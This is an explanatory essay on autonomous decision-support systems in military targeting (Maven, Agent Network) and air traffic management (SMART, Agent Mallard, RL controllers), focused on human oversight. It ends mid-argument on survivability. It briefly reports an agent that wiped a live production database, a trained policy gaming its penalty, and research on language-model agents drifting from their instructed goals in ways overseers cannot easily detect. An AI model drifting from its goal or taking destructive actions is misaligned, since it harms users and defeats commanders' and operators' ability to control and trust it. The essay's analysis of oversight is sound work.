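# Autonomous decision-support systems in military command and air traffic control: adaptability, survivability, emergent behaviour and human oversight

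## What autonomous decision-support systems do

A decision-support system is software that gives a person analyses, predictions or recommendations for a decision. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines military decision-support systems in nearly the same words and lists uses ranging from deciding whom or what to attack to deciding whom to detain and for how long. An autonomous decision-support system also chooses for itself what to look at, how to plan or when to make a recommendation, and it may carry out some steps without being asked. The operator is the person who uses or supervises such a system, such as a targeting officer or an air traffic controller.

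Armed forces and air traffic services have both adopted autonomous decision-support systems to help them direct many moving things at once, with incomplete information, where a mistake can kill. Advocates argue that these systems make a force or an airspace more adaptable and harder to disable. Critics answer that the systems behave in ways nobody specified and work faster than their operators can check. Two examples are now in use in the United States. The military uses the Maven Smart System to find and propose targets, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) to propose changes to routes and schedules.

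### Maven: from sensor data to a proposed strike

Command and control means setting a force's aims and adjusting its actions as events unfold. A headquarters collects reports, forms a picture of where everyone is, decides what to do, gives orders, looks at the results and starts again. Military writers often describe this cycle as the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), a scheme devised by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) use the loop in *Stop Saying "AI"* to show where decision support comes in. Mostly it helps people observe and orient by sifting raw intelligence and assembling one picture from scattered data. It can also help them decide by generating and ranking courses of action.

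*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the US military used Maven, a decision-support system built by Palantir, in the air and missile campaign that began on 28 February 2026. The article draws largely on a talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. To locate an enemy radar station, for example, Maven merges data from different sensors, such as the station's radar signals, a satellite image of the site and perhaps an intercepted message, into a "common operating picture" of the battlefield. The station then appears on a target list. Commanders can generate such lists by type (radar stations, missile batteries, communications nodes, senior commanders) and rank them by strategic importance. Next, the software works out which friendly unit is best placed to strike the station and drafts a course of action for that unit, including the direction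 of attack and the munitions. A commander selects the target and the strike package by clicking on a screen. After the strike, Maven can analyse the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

Klare writes that human officers "supposedly" review every target before a strike order goes out, but he does not give their rank or post. He describes this review in less detail than any other step, although it matters most. Observers he cites worry that target lists are produced so quickly that officers have less and less time to review them. Stanley emphasised convenience. Commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems, and now they use one to go from identifying a target to acting on it.

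### SMART and the two jobs of air traffic control

To see what SMART does and does not touch, it helps to know that air traffic control consists of two rather different jobs.

The first is keeping aircraft apart. Air traffic services divide the sky into blocks of airspace called sectors, each run by a controller or a small team. The controller's main duty is to maintain separation, the minimum distance between aircraft, which in en-route airspace is typically either 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. When a flight reaches the edge of a sector, the controller hands it off to the next one and tells the pilot which radio frequency to change to. In the United States, 22 air route traffic control centers handle high-altitude traffic, while other facilities manage the airspace around airports.

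The second job is managing traffic flow, which means keeping demand for an airport or a sector of airspace within its capacity. If a storm cuts an airport from sixty arrivals an hour to forty, a traffic manager has to decide which flights wait on the ground and which take another route, preferably before they leave. Traffic managers work hours ahead and do not steer individual aircraft. Their errors usually cause delays, whereas an error in separation can cause a collision within a minute or two. Bryan Bedford, the FAA's administrator, told a Senate committee in 2026 that the agency had historically managed traffic flow "tactically", reacting to capacity shortages as they occurred, and that it had to become strategic.

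The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes the tool as a "planning layer" that works alongside existing systems. SMART takes in roughly 200 data streams, including airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and the number of controllers on duty, and forecasts where too many flights will need the same airspace. According to the FAA, as reported by Scripps News, it helped one flight from Tampa to Dallas save 42 minutes.

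A change of that kind begins when the tool forecasts congestion and proposes another route or departure time. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington analyse the output and send recommendations to the agency's national Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia. The recommendations then go to local air traffic control facilities, where managers decide whether to adopt them. Controllers remain responsible for separating the flight from others in either case. A change can also come through the airlines. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December 2026 that the FAA was testing the tool with carriers to help them find better routes for the flight plans they submit.

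The FAA started using SMART around the Washington area's three large airports on 21 September 2026 and extended it to all 22 centers on 10 November. By the agency's count, 180 flights had by then taken a different route with the system's help, and on average each arrived 10 minutes sooner and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel. That is a small number of flights, fewer than four a day, and the FAA's figures, as AVweb reports them, include no comparison with what traffic managers would have arranged unaided. The figures show that people found some of the recommendations worth accepting. They do not measure safety, though FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* notes that the tool is meant to cut delays and cancellations, not to improve safety.

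"The machine never makes a decision," said Phillip Buckendorf, whose company Air Space Intelligence built SMART under a 12-year, $875 million contract, in an interview carried in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*. He explained that the tool serves traffic managers, who can accept or ignore its advice. The FAA says that SMART cannot take control of an aircraft, that staff review all of its recommendations and that local leaders can decline them, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called the tool essentially "dumb AI", Shepardson reports in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*.

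On the day SMART launched, Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat whose Virginia district includes Reagan National Airport, called for its immediate suspension and accused the FAA of using his constituents as "guinea pigs". Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'* reports that he had learned that nobody consulted controllers on the design or trained them on the tool beforehand, and that controllers had heard it could adjust schedules and potentially even routes. The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, neither vouched for the system nor opposed it. In a statement quoted in WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, the union said it had taken no part in the "design, testing, or implementation of SMART" and therefore could not speak to the effect on its members.

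Graham (2026) reported on 2 October, in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, that a conversation with Bedford had eased some of Beyer's worries. A week later, Beyer helped lead a letter in which more than two dozen lawmakers asked for a pause because they had seen no safety evaluation or testing reports. House Democrats then asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*.

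The nationwide expansion came fifty days into a validation period that the FAA had planned to last ninety, and 24 House Democrats wrote again to ask what data had justified it. Davis reports in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that, according to officials, phased testing, staff training and assessments came before the expansion. But when a member at the 1 December hearing pressed Bedford for benchmarks showing that SMART was ready to expand, Bedford identified no specific ones, MeriTalk reports. He pointed instead to a safety officer working within the project and to the tool's separation from controllers' systems.

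SMART uses predictive machine learning, according to Davis, so its likely failure is a bad forecast. The request to the Government Accountability Office warned that SMART might "hallucinate" safety-critical information, but that is a fault of generative models, which compose text. SMART also did not cause the nationwide ground stop of 13 November, three days after the expansion. AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* reports that the FAA traced the stop to a telecommunications failure and ruled SMART out because the platform feeds nothing directly into the air traffic control system.

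These assurances do not really address the central objection, though. The FAA and the manufacturer keep explaining who decides, but the lawmakers want to know whether anyone has shown that the advice is good and whether the people who receive it have learned how to judge it. Both sides could be right. A facility manager's freedom to decline a recommendation is only as useful as the manager's ability to tell a good one from a bad one.

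The two jobs are also less separate than the phrase "planning layer" suggests, because a flow decision changes the traffic that reaches a controller. NASA researchers saw a related effect in the simulations behind *Agent-Based Support for Distributed Air/Ground Traffic Management Simulation Research*, by Callantine, Prevôt and colleagues, where upstream controllers' handling of arriving aircraft strongly affected the strategies of controllers further down the line. SMART can therefore affect controllers' sectors even if it is kept out of their consoles, though this is not evidence that it endangers anyone.

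### Agent Network

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a system that is meant to apply agents to battle management and targeting, with less prompting than Maven needs. In computing, an agent is a program that perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. An agentic system consists of one or more agents, now usually built on a large language model, and it plans over many steps, uses tools and keeps memory.

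The Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The Pentagon's digital and AI office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe, and Central and South America. Contractors include Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, which supplies software for coordinating agents. The department says the system "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

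How much this statement rules out depends on the meaning of "select". If selecting a target means designating it for attack, the statement is clear enough, and Agent Network, like Maven, requires a person's approval. But agents that monitor everything continuously also make an earlier selection, when they determine which developments to bring to a commander's attention and which three or four options to present. The commander cannot choose an option that is never shown. The announcement does not exclude this earlier selection, which is the system's purpose. It makes Agent Network an autonomous decision-support system in the full sense, because the software determines what to examine and when to alert the commander.

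There is some unease outside the programme about supervision. In *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, a defence intelligence security official with no direct part in Agent Network told Defense One that there was general enthusiasm for letting people across the department build their own agents. The official also said that tracking each agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing them all will be nearly impossible. These comments come from one anonymous source and concern agents across the whole department. Illia Pashkov, who runs a company in the field, told the outlet about agents that compress weeks of analysts' work into an afternoon, but also about a firm whose agent wiped a live production database.

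### Stages of automation and the place of the human

In 2000 the engineering psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided any task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Software can take over each stage to a greater or lesser degree. Comparing decision-support systems stage by stage is more precise than using phrases such as "the human decides" or "the machine decides", which are too coarse to distinguish them.

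An example from the ICRC shows where analysis becomes choice. Software that classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle is doing analysis. If it reports 85% confidence that the vehicle is an enemy battle tank and adds that long-range artillery is the best response, it has moved on to choice. A person may still make the final decision in both cases, but in the second the software has already recommended one.

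Systems also differ in how much control a person has over an action. Some need a person's approval before acting, some act unless a person vetoes the action, and some only inform a person before or after acting. The easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing, for example because of overload or a broken radio link. A system that needs approval will not act, one subject to a veto will go ahead, and one that only informs will act whether or not anyone is there.

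The same task can be automated to different degrees. Callantine and colleagues planned studies in which pilots and software agents would share responsibility for avoiding other aircraft. In one version, the agents detect a conflict and the pilots resolve it. In another, the agents also propose several solutions, and the pilots choose one and carry it out. In faster-than-real-time simulations without people, the agents both detect and resolve the conflict.

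The table places four kinds of system on the scale.

| System | Gathering and analysis | Choice | Action | Position of the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | Software | Software proposes, an officer decides | Military units | Must approve |
| SMART | Software | Software proposes, FAA staff and local managers decide | Airlines, controllers and pilots | Must approve |
| Airborne collision avoidance | Software | Software | Pilot, or the autopilot on some aircraft | Carries out the instruction, or can override it |
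| Autonomous weapon | Software | Software | Software | Can veto, or is only informed |

Airliners have carried the collision-avoidance system in the table, known as TCAS, since the early 1990s. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, estimates how soon they will be dangerously close and, if time is short, instructs the pilot to climb or descend. The units in the two aircraft coordinate so that one goes up and the other down. The pilot has a few seconds to respond to a single instruction and, under the rules, must follow it even if a controller has just ordered the opposite. On some Airbus types, the autopilot flies the manoeuvre unless the pilot takes over, which leaves the pilot with a veto. TCAS follows fixed rules, yet it has more authority over the decision than Maven, which includes a language model, so more sophisticated software does not necessarily have more authority. People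 gave TCAS its authority because its task is narrow and leaves no time for discussion.

An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, finds and attacks targets without a further human decision. Wood and colleagues distinguish weapons in which software takes over only for the "last mile", for instance after the link to the operator has failed, from weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement. With the first kind, a person may have approved the specific target before the software took over. With the second, a person can at most veto the attack. A ship's defensive gun in automatic mode, for example, fires at an incoming missile unless the crew stops it, but once an autonomous drone has flown out of radio range, nobody can stop it.

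Maven and SMART share a cell in the last column because both require a person's approval, but the scale does not show how much that approval covers. The ICRC warns that when one system merges several analyses that people used to carry out separately, the human role can shrink to "either approving or negating a proposed plan", leaving people to judge only whether to rely on the system at all. Maven made this kind of merger when it replaced eight or nine systems with one. A SMART recommendation, by contrast, goes through specialists, the Command Center and local managers, and it concerns a flight that other people will keep safe in any case.

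### From written rules to agents

Decision-support systems go back to the 1970s. Wood and colleagues recount that the early ones relied on intricate decision trees, which are chains of if-then questions that programmers wrote by hand and gradually enriched with experts' knowledge. Such a system always gives the same output for the same input, so its operators can learn what to expect and trace why it gave a particular answer. But it handles poorly anything its programmers could not express as a rule.

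In the 1990s and 2000s researchers began to build rules into agents that could run a job from start to finish. Air traffic control was a natural place to try this because NASA already had advisory tools that helped controllers schedule and guide arriving flights, and its large simulations were expensive. Callantine and colleagues count at least 37 people for a single run, including stand-ins who controlled the neighbouring sectors. The stand-ins varied in how they worked, which made the results harder to interpret, and they had contributed to losses of separation. In an earlier trial, Callantine had let three rule-based agents control arriving traffic in nine simulated scenarios, issuing headings, altitudes and speeds over a simulated data link. The two agents controlling high-altitude sectors rarely allowed a separation violation, even in heavy traffic. The third, whose rules were written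 in the same style, had to merge streams of descending aircraft at low altitude and had difficulty planning the turns.

With machine learning, developers train a model on many images labelled "missile" instead of writing out what a missile looks like. The model is then used to estimate how closely a new object matches. This method handles far messier data, but its output is probabilistic, and operators find it harder to see the assumptions behind it. Project Maven began with this method. The Pentagon set it up in 2017 to search drone footage of Middle Eastern battlegrounds for possible militant hideouts, and over the following years Palantir expanded it to cover many kinds of data and to make recommendations, Klare writes. Anthropic's language model Claude became part of Maven in late 2024. By May 2026 the US government had barred Anthropic from serving the military, over the company's refusal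 to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and had recruited OpenAI and others to replace it.

The generations overlap. MetaConstellation, another Palantir product that Wood and colleagues describe, uses learned models to recognise vehicles in satellite images, but it also sends alerts based on rules the operator has written, and the company says it answers questions in plain English. SMART is new in 2026, but it is a forecasting tool of the earlier machine-learning generation. Agent Network belongs to the latest generation, in which language-model agents search and draft options by themselves. The Department of War promises to test it rigorously "throughout development and fielding", so commanders will be using the system before testing is finished, a sequence that lawmakers object to in SMART.

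## Flexibility and adaptability

Advocates promise that decision-support software will make a force or an airspace more adaptable. They can mean several things by this, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

Flexibility is the range of situations and responses a system's designers provided for. Adaptability is the capacity to change behaviour usefully in conditions nobody specified in advance. West, Keene and colleagues, in *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, an article for the Australian Army, liken flexibility to a fixed menu; in those terms, adapting means changing the menu. A multi-role aircraft is flexible because its crew can switch between established roles.

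Robustness is the ability to keep performing under disturbance without changing behaviour, as an armoured vehicle does when it takes repeated hits. Learning is a change in what a system has stored, based on experience. It neither guarantees adaptability nor is required for it. A program may learn for weeks in a simulator but stop learning when it enters service with its parameters frozen. A planner with fixed rules can work out a sequence of turns and climbs for an arrangement of aircraft that no controller has ever met, without learning anything.

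How adaptable a system is depends largely on where one draws its boundary. West and colleagues give the example of a drone that fails to recognise a new enemy uniform until specialists retrain its image model overnight. The drone cannot adapt on its own in this example, but a system that also includes the specialists and the data link connecting them to the drone is quite adaptable.

### Three time scales

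Replanning during a task takes seconds or minutes. It changes the plan but not the goal, the software or the categories the software uses. Updating between missions takes hours or days and requires someone to, for instance, retrain a model, change a control setting or swap a radio. Redesign takes months or years because it introduces new hardware or new kinds of behaviour and usually requires recertification.

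Adapting quickly on one timescale does not make up for adapting slowly on another. If an image model cannot detect targets under the enemy's new camouflage, a planner that recomputes every few seconds will keep relying on its flawed output until somebody retrains the model.

### How different systems adapt

A system with fixed rules, such as airborne collision avoidance, responds to each traffic condition with the action its rules specify, chosen from a fixed set. West and colleagues describe a drone jammer that becomes useless once the opponent shifts to another frequency band, because the operator cannot change the band it jams.

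Engineers give an optimiser a quantity to minimise, such as fuel or delay, and constraints, such as minimum separation. The program then searches for the plan that scores best. If a storm closes a route, the constraints change and the program solves the problem again, and it may find a plan that no expert had listed. However, it can only take into account what the engineers put into the formula. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath et al., 2026) reports that in air traffic research such programs have often been too slow for crowded sectors, and that their solutions can be mathematically valid but look erratic to a controller.

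Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, does most of its computation before the system enters service. In a simulator, the program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and adjusts itself to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The result is a policy, a function that turns a description of the situation into an action. In service, the policy selects actions almost instantly but usually no longer learns. It can handle a new situation only to the extent that it resembles those in training, and otherwise needs more training.

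A language-model agent starts from a goal in ordinary words. It breaks the goal into subgoals, picks a tool or source for the first one, adds the result to its working text and revises the remaining subgoals if they no longer fit. It doesn't have to be retrained, because new information arrives as text. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) outlines a planning system of this kind. One agent assigns supply, strike and intelligence collection to three subagents, combines their answers into courses of action, and changes its priorities when the opponent moves or the weather changes. This is the broadest of the four forms of adaptation and the hardest to predict. Each step depends on the results of earlier ones, so two runs from the same starting point can produce quite different plans.

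### Agent Mallard

Kent and colleagues designed Agent Mallard to combine rules that a controller can read with some of an optimiser's ability to search. It keeps aircraft separated in airspace where they follow predefined satellite-guided routes instead of headings that a controller improvises. Each route has a parallel lane 3.5 nautical miles to either side, so the two outer lanes are 7 miles apart. Aircraft stay within 1 mile of their lane's line. Two aircraft in opposite outer lanes therefore remain at least 5 miles apart, the usual en-route minimum, and Mallard only has to choose lanes, levels and speeds.

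It repeats the following cycle every few seconds:

1. It takes the position, speed and flight plan of every aircraft in the sector, or due there within 15 minutes, and drafts the most efficient plan for each as if the others did not exist.
2. It runs all the plans forward for up to an hour in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the airspace. It repeats the run with different winds and slower pilots, and with radio contact lost.
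3. If two aircraft come too close, it takes the earliest such conflict and classifies it by vertical movement, relative heading and relative speed. There are 36 combinations, and for each class experts have ranked a list of remedies. For two aircraft meeting head-on at the same level, the list begins with a change of lanes and goes on to a descent.
4. It replaces only the part of each plan that caused the conflict, then simulates the whole sector again in case the remedy has created a new problem elsewhere. If three remedies in a row leave a conflict standing, it undoes the last one and tries the next on the list.
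5. It accepts the first plan that keeps everyone apart. It ties each instruction to a condition, such as "when lateral separation exceeds 5 miles", and not to a clock time, so the plan still makes sense if an aircraft runs late.

Mallard replans so often that it could easily keep reversing its own decisions. To prevent this, once it has moved an aircraft right to resolve a conflict, it may move that aircraft further right but not back until the two aircraft have passed each other. If the search fails, Mallard sends both aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a person. Kent and colleagues count this outcome as a failure.

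As a result, a controller can trace any instruction to the conflict that prompted it and the remedy chosen, but Mallard generates no new types of manoeuvre. Its designers also assume that there is no severe weather and that the route structure holds. When a large storm forces aircraft off the routes, people or other tools take over. In the terms above, Mallard is very flexible but only slightly adaptable, and it stops working at about the point where a sector most needs adaptability. The limit of three remedies also looks tight. As published, the algorithm uses one remedy for each conflict, so four unrelated conflicts within the hour would seem to exceed the limit, although Kent and colleagues say that it can be raised.

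The evidence so far is limited. Active UK controllers and instructors walked through example scenarios, said that the logic broadly matched their own and suggested changes to the rankings. Mallard was also run on a small subset of training scenarios with isolated conflicts. Early results indicated that it could resolve these conflicts without causing others. Kent and colleagues give no success rate, computing time or comparison with human controllers, and Mallard has not yet taken the full examination that the project devised for its agents, which is modelled on the one for trainee controllers.

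### The action-stacking study

The same British programme, Project Bluebird, also works on agents that learn, with some of the same researchers. Learned agents tend to issue a stream of tiny corrections that no pilot could follow and no radio frequency could carry. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*.

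They trained policies in an artificial sector with one or two aircraft. Each episode simulated half an hour, with a decision every six seconds. In the main navigation task, the policy had five possible actions: turning either of two aircraft 10 degrees left or right, or doing nothing. When it was rewarded only for keeping to the route and leaving the sector at the right point, it issued an average of 113 instructions per episode, many of which cancelled one another out.

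The researchers then added a penalty for frequent instructions. At each step the penalty is *n*/10 − 1, where *n* is the number of steps since the last instruction, and it reaches zero after ten steps, or one minute. A single instruction therefore incurs a total penalty of about 5.5 points before weighting. Seven instructions spread out over many minutes incur about 38.5 points, but seven in immediate succession incur only about 11.5. So the policy learned to wait and then issue a burst of instructions, and the average number fell to 14.5.

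Action stacking, the last step, requires no further training. When the policy begins a burst of turns, the surrounding software pauses simulated time and queries the policy repeatedly, adding up the turns as long as they are for the same aircraft and in the same direction. Seven right turns of 10 degrees become "turn right 70 degrees". This halved the average again, to 7.2. A comparison policy with 37 possible actions, which could order turns of up to 90 degrees directly, averaged 6.3, but the difference was not statistically significant.

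Keeping the aircraft apart was much harder. After similar training of more than 30 million steps, the stacked policy let two aircraft come within 5 miles of each other once in 100 episodes, and the 37-action policy did so nine times. This is decent evidence that the smaller set of actions makes learning easier, though it comes from only one trained policy of each kind. But the stacked policy now issued 81 instructions per episode, or one every 22 seconds for two aircraft, which exceeds the study's target of fewer than 30 per aircraft. Both aircraft also stayed at one level throughout. One loss of separation in 100 encounters would be far too many in service, and nobody is proposing to use the policy there.

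The two projects illustrate a trade-off between adaptability and transparency. Stacking makes the learning agent's output readable, because a controller can check an instruction such as "Turn right 70 degrees" and say it over the radio. It does not explain why the agent chose that instruction, since the reason is spread across the weights of a neural network. Mallard can show which conflict it found and which remedy it tried first, but a learning agent can in principle discover a manoeuvre that no expert put on a list. No one has yet published a run of the two agents on the same traffic, so it is unknown how much performance Mallard gives up for its transparency.

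### The military case for adapting faster

In air traffic control, the weather does not study the controller's habits and work around them. An opponent does, which is why military writers press the case for adaptability harder. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Opponents change their tactics during a campaign.
2. Plans and trained models that stay fixed therefore go stale.
3. Software can revise them faster than people can unaided.
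4. The side that revises faster gains an advantage.

West and colleagues recount three cases, all taken from press and think-tank reports. US Marines on an exercise got past an AI surveillance system by somersaulting and by hiding under cardboard boxes, neither of which was in its training data. In Ukraine in mid-2022, new Russian camouflage and decoys confused the recognition software on small drones. Soldiers and remote volunteers retrained it on new images and sent out a patch within days. On a NATO exercise, jamming cut the radio links to a unit's robotic vehicles, so technicians fitted different radios and an optical link overnight. Trained models clearly can go stale, sometimes within a day, but in the two cases where the affected side recovered, people made the changes. For the Marines' exercise, West and colleagues say only that retraining would have fixed the problem.

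West and colleagues judge adapting robotic systems during contact with the enemy "unrealistic with current technology", but consider it practical between engagements. By adaptation they mean changing the system itself, such as its models, equipment and control settings, rather than replanning during a fight. Their precedent is electronic warfare, where specialists already update aircraft with new radar signatures in or near the theatre of operations. They want to update robotic systems in a similar way within 24 to 72 hours, by retrieving the machine's data, retraining the model, testing it in a local simulator, approving it within limits agreed beforehand and sending it out.

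The Australian forces cannot do this at present. According to the article, they have no unit for the job and no uniformed specialists, and changing software in the field typically triggers several stages of certification. But West and colleagues worry that improvised fixes like the Ukrainian one bypass quality checks and leave different drones running different software. A force that updates its models every night has to accept less testing of each update or find a much faster way to test.

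Language-model agents can adapt to some extent without retraining, because they can take in a new report during an engagement and act on it. This helps when the new information can be put into words, but it does not help an image model detect objects under a new type of camouflage net.

The conclusion depends on the fourth premise, which has the least support. West and colleagues base it on military history, but they don't measure in any of their cases whether the faster side did better. A common source for the idea is Boyd's OODA loop, but Richard and colleagues point out that the loop follows a single decision-maker and leaves out authorisation, the levels of command and the flow of information between them. If a plan takes 20 minutes to draft, an hour to approve and two hours to carry out because the aircraft have to refuel, cutting the drafting to one minute shortens the whole process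 by only about a tenth. Faster drafting is useful when drafting causes most of the delay, which may often be the case in air defence and seldom in a land campaign.

### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has run the most direct public tests of the third premise. Its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, began in Las Vegas in June 2025. Software teams get about two weeks to build a tool for one part of a battle manager's job, and military crews then work through simulated problems. The second event covered matching weapons to targets, and the third, in September 2025, covered complete courses of action across air, sea, space and cyberspace.

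The software was much faster than people. In the first event, average decision time fell sevenfold, Elizabeth Frost, a researcher at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told the Dayton Daily News in *Air Force advances AI tools*. For the second, Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude as saying that staff produced three options in about 16 minutes, while the tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. In the third, the tools took under a minute and people took about 19 minutes.

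The multiples reported for the second event are less reliable than they appear. Breaking Defense calculated a 400-fold advantage by dividing the number of options by the time taken. Comparing only the time each side took to deliver its list gives a 120-fold advantage. Colonel John Ohlund, the programme's director, put it at 16-fold (quoted in Collins, 2026, *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*). His figure may include the time crews spent working with the tools, since the final demonstrations compared crews with and without software.

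In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, the Air Force's own account, Henley reports that the tools in the second event generated 30 times as many options as people alone. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. Ohlund welcomed the choice this gives commanders. But no crew can read 300 options, so the software's ranking would narrow them early, as the agents do in Agent Network.

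The accounts differ on how usable the plans were. Henley reports that accuracy in the second event was "on par" with people's, and that a single change to one algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. General Claude told reporters that the machine-made plans were not necessarily all workable. The errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in particular weather. Both accounts can be true, since people make mistakes as well. But if machines are as accurate as people and produce 30 times as many plans, they produce about 30 times as many bad ones. At 70% validity, 90 of 300 plans would not work, and subtle errors take the most expertise to find.

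In the third event, reviewers judged 97% of the best tool's courses of action viable and tactically valid, against 48% of those made by people, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. This compares the best of several tools with typical human performance, and the Air Force's account gives no score for the other tools. Ohlund gave more caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the crews under stress and given them problems outside their normal training, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing, and the people forgot parts of it. The company behind the winning tool had reworked all the briefing's text and spreadsheets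 so that its software could process them. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out, and Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for operational use.

Organisers also could not fully simulate the weather, so they announced its effects by hand, as a closed airfield or a delay. The tools in the third event may therefore never have faced the sort of error that General Claude described after the second. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, which is encouraging, but Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the outputs "80% solutions" and treated them as a starting point.

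These results mostly show flexibility, which is less than the military argument needs. The tools drafted plans very quickly from material that people had prepared for them, and the best did so more accurately than tired people working outside their specialism. To test adaptability, the organisers would have to change something that the developers had not prepared for and measure how long it took to produce a good new plan. Later events have moved in this direction. In May 2026 the Air Force chained together three tools, one to identify objects, one to match weapons to them and one to draft courses of action. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, an air battle manager said afterwards that the team could finish five or six taskings in the time that one used to take, but analysis of the data was still under way. The scenarios in the July 2026 event included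 real-time changes to the rules of engagement, which is much closer to a test of adaptability, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for how well the tools handled them.

Research outside the Air Force adds a little. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) found that software could analyse alternatives during a ground battle quickly enough to be useful in certain scenarios. Where it was too slow, the study suggests an "anytime" algorithm, which offers its best answer so far and keeps improving it. The study leaves open whether unfinished results can serve as the starting point when the situation changes, which is central to replanning. Better systems may exist in secret, and Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, note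 that secrecy makes the maturity of these tools hard for outsiders to judge.

### Adaptation or goal drift

Mallard has a fixed numerical goal, to keep aircraft at least 5 miles or 1,000 feet apart, and replanning cannot change it. A commander's intent, by contrast, is a few sentences of prose, and armies that practise mission command deliberately leave the means open so that subordinates can respond to what they find. A language-model agent working to such an intent has to interpret it, and keep interpreting it as the situation changes.

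Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart over time from the goal in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured it by exposing agents to competing goals, or by having them first pursue another goal as a means to an end, and comparing their behaviour with a neutral baseline. Some runs exceeded 100,000 tokens (word fragments). Every agent tended to drift more when it had to adapt over a long period under adversarial pressure. This seems to be partly because agents rely more on patterns in their accumulated text as it grows. The models date from May 2025 or earlier, so current ones may drift by different amounts. The findings are still a concern for military use, because a long campaign against a thinking opponent involves all the conditions that made drift worse.

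Drift matters more because it is hard to spot. Richard and colleagues imagine a system that coordinates several levels of command and reorders priorities as a campaign unfolds. The system is doing its job if it reorders them in response to new intelligence, but has drifted if it does so because it has misread the commander's intent, and the output can be identical in both cases. For example, if the order is to keep a supply road open, the system might move surveillance drones from the road to an enemy artillery battery. It may have received a report that the battery will soon have the road in range, or it may have begun to treat destroying enemy guns as the purpose of the operation. The commander sees the same drone movements either way. Units lower down then receive new tasks that follow from the change, and it is equally unclear whether those tasks serve the commander's intent.

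A log can show that the report about the battery arrived before the drones moved, but not that it caused them to move. Rerunning the episode without the report could show whether the drones would have moved anyway, but an agent whose behaviour varies between runs would need many repetitions, and a headquarters in the middle of an operation has no time for them. Researchers have proposed measures of how well an agent keeps to its goal, which Richard and colleagues describe as early and not yet standard. In some cases the log may not contain the answer at all, because the order was vague and only the commander can say whether guarding the road included attacking the guns. The system could ask the commander, but if it has to ask before every change of priority, it can adapt no faster than the commander can reply.

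## Survivability: whether spreading decisions makes a system harder to disable

A system that relies on its commander's replies stops working if an enemy destroys the headquarters or jams the radio link. Advocates of autonomous decision support want to let many units decide for themselves, so that no single attack or failure can stop them all.

Survivability is a system's ability to keep performing its essential function after damage, attack or loss of parts. A military force whose function is to destroy missile launchers can survive even if it loses many of its aircraft. In air traffic control, survivability means continuing to provide a safe service. Controllers can usually keep everyone safe by stopping departures and landing the flights already in the air, but this stops the service. A military force under attack cannot suspend its operations in this way.

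### The argument and the mosaic idea

The case for distributed autonomy has four premises:

1. A central headquarters or control centre is a single point of failure.
2. Local units that are able to decide can continue without it.
3. Their decisions will stay consistent with the common aim.
4. They will not all fail for the same reason.

If all four hold, distributed autonomy raises survivability.

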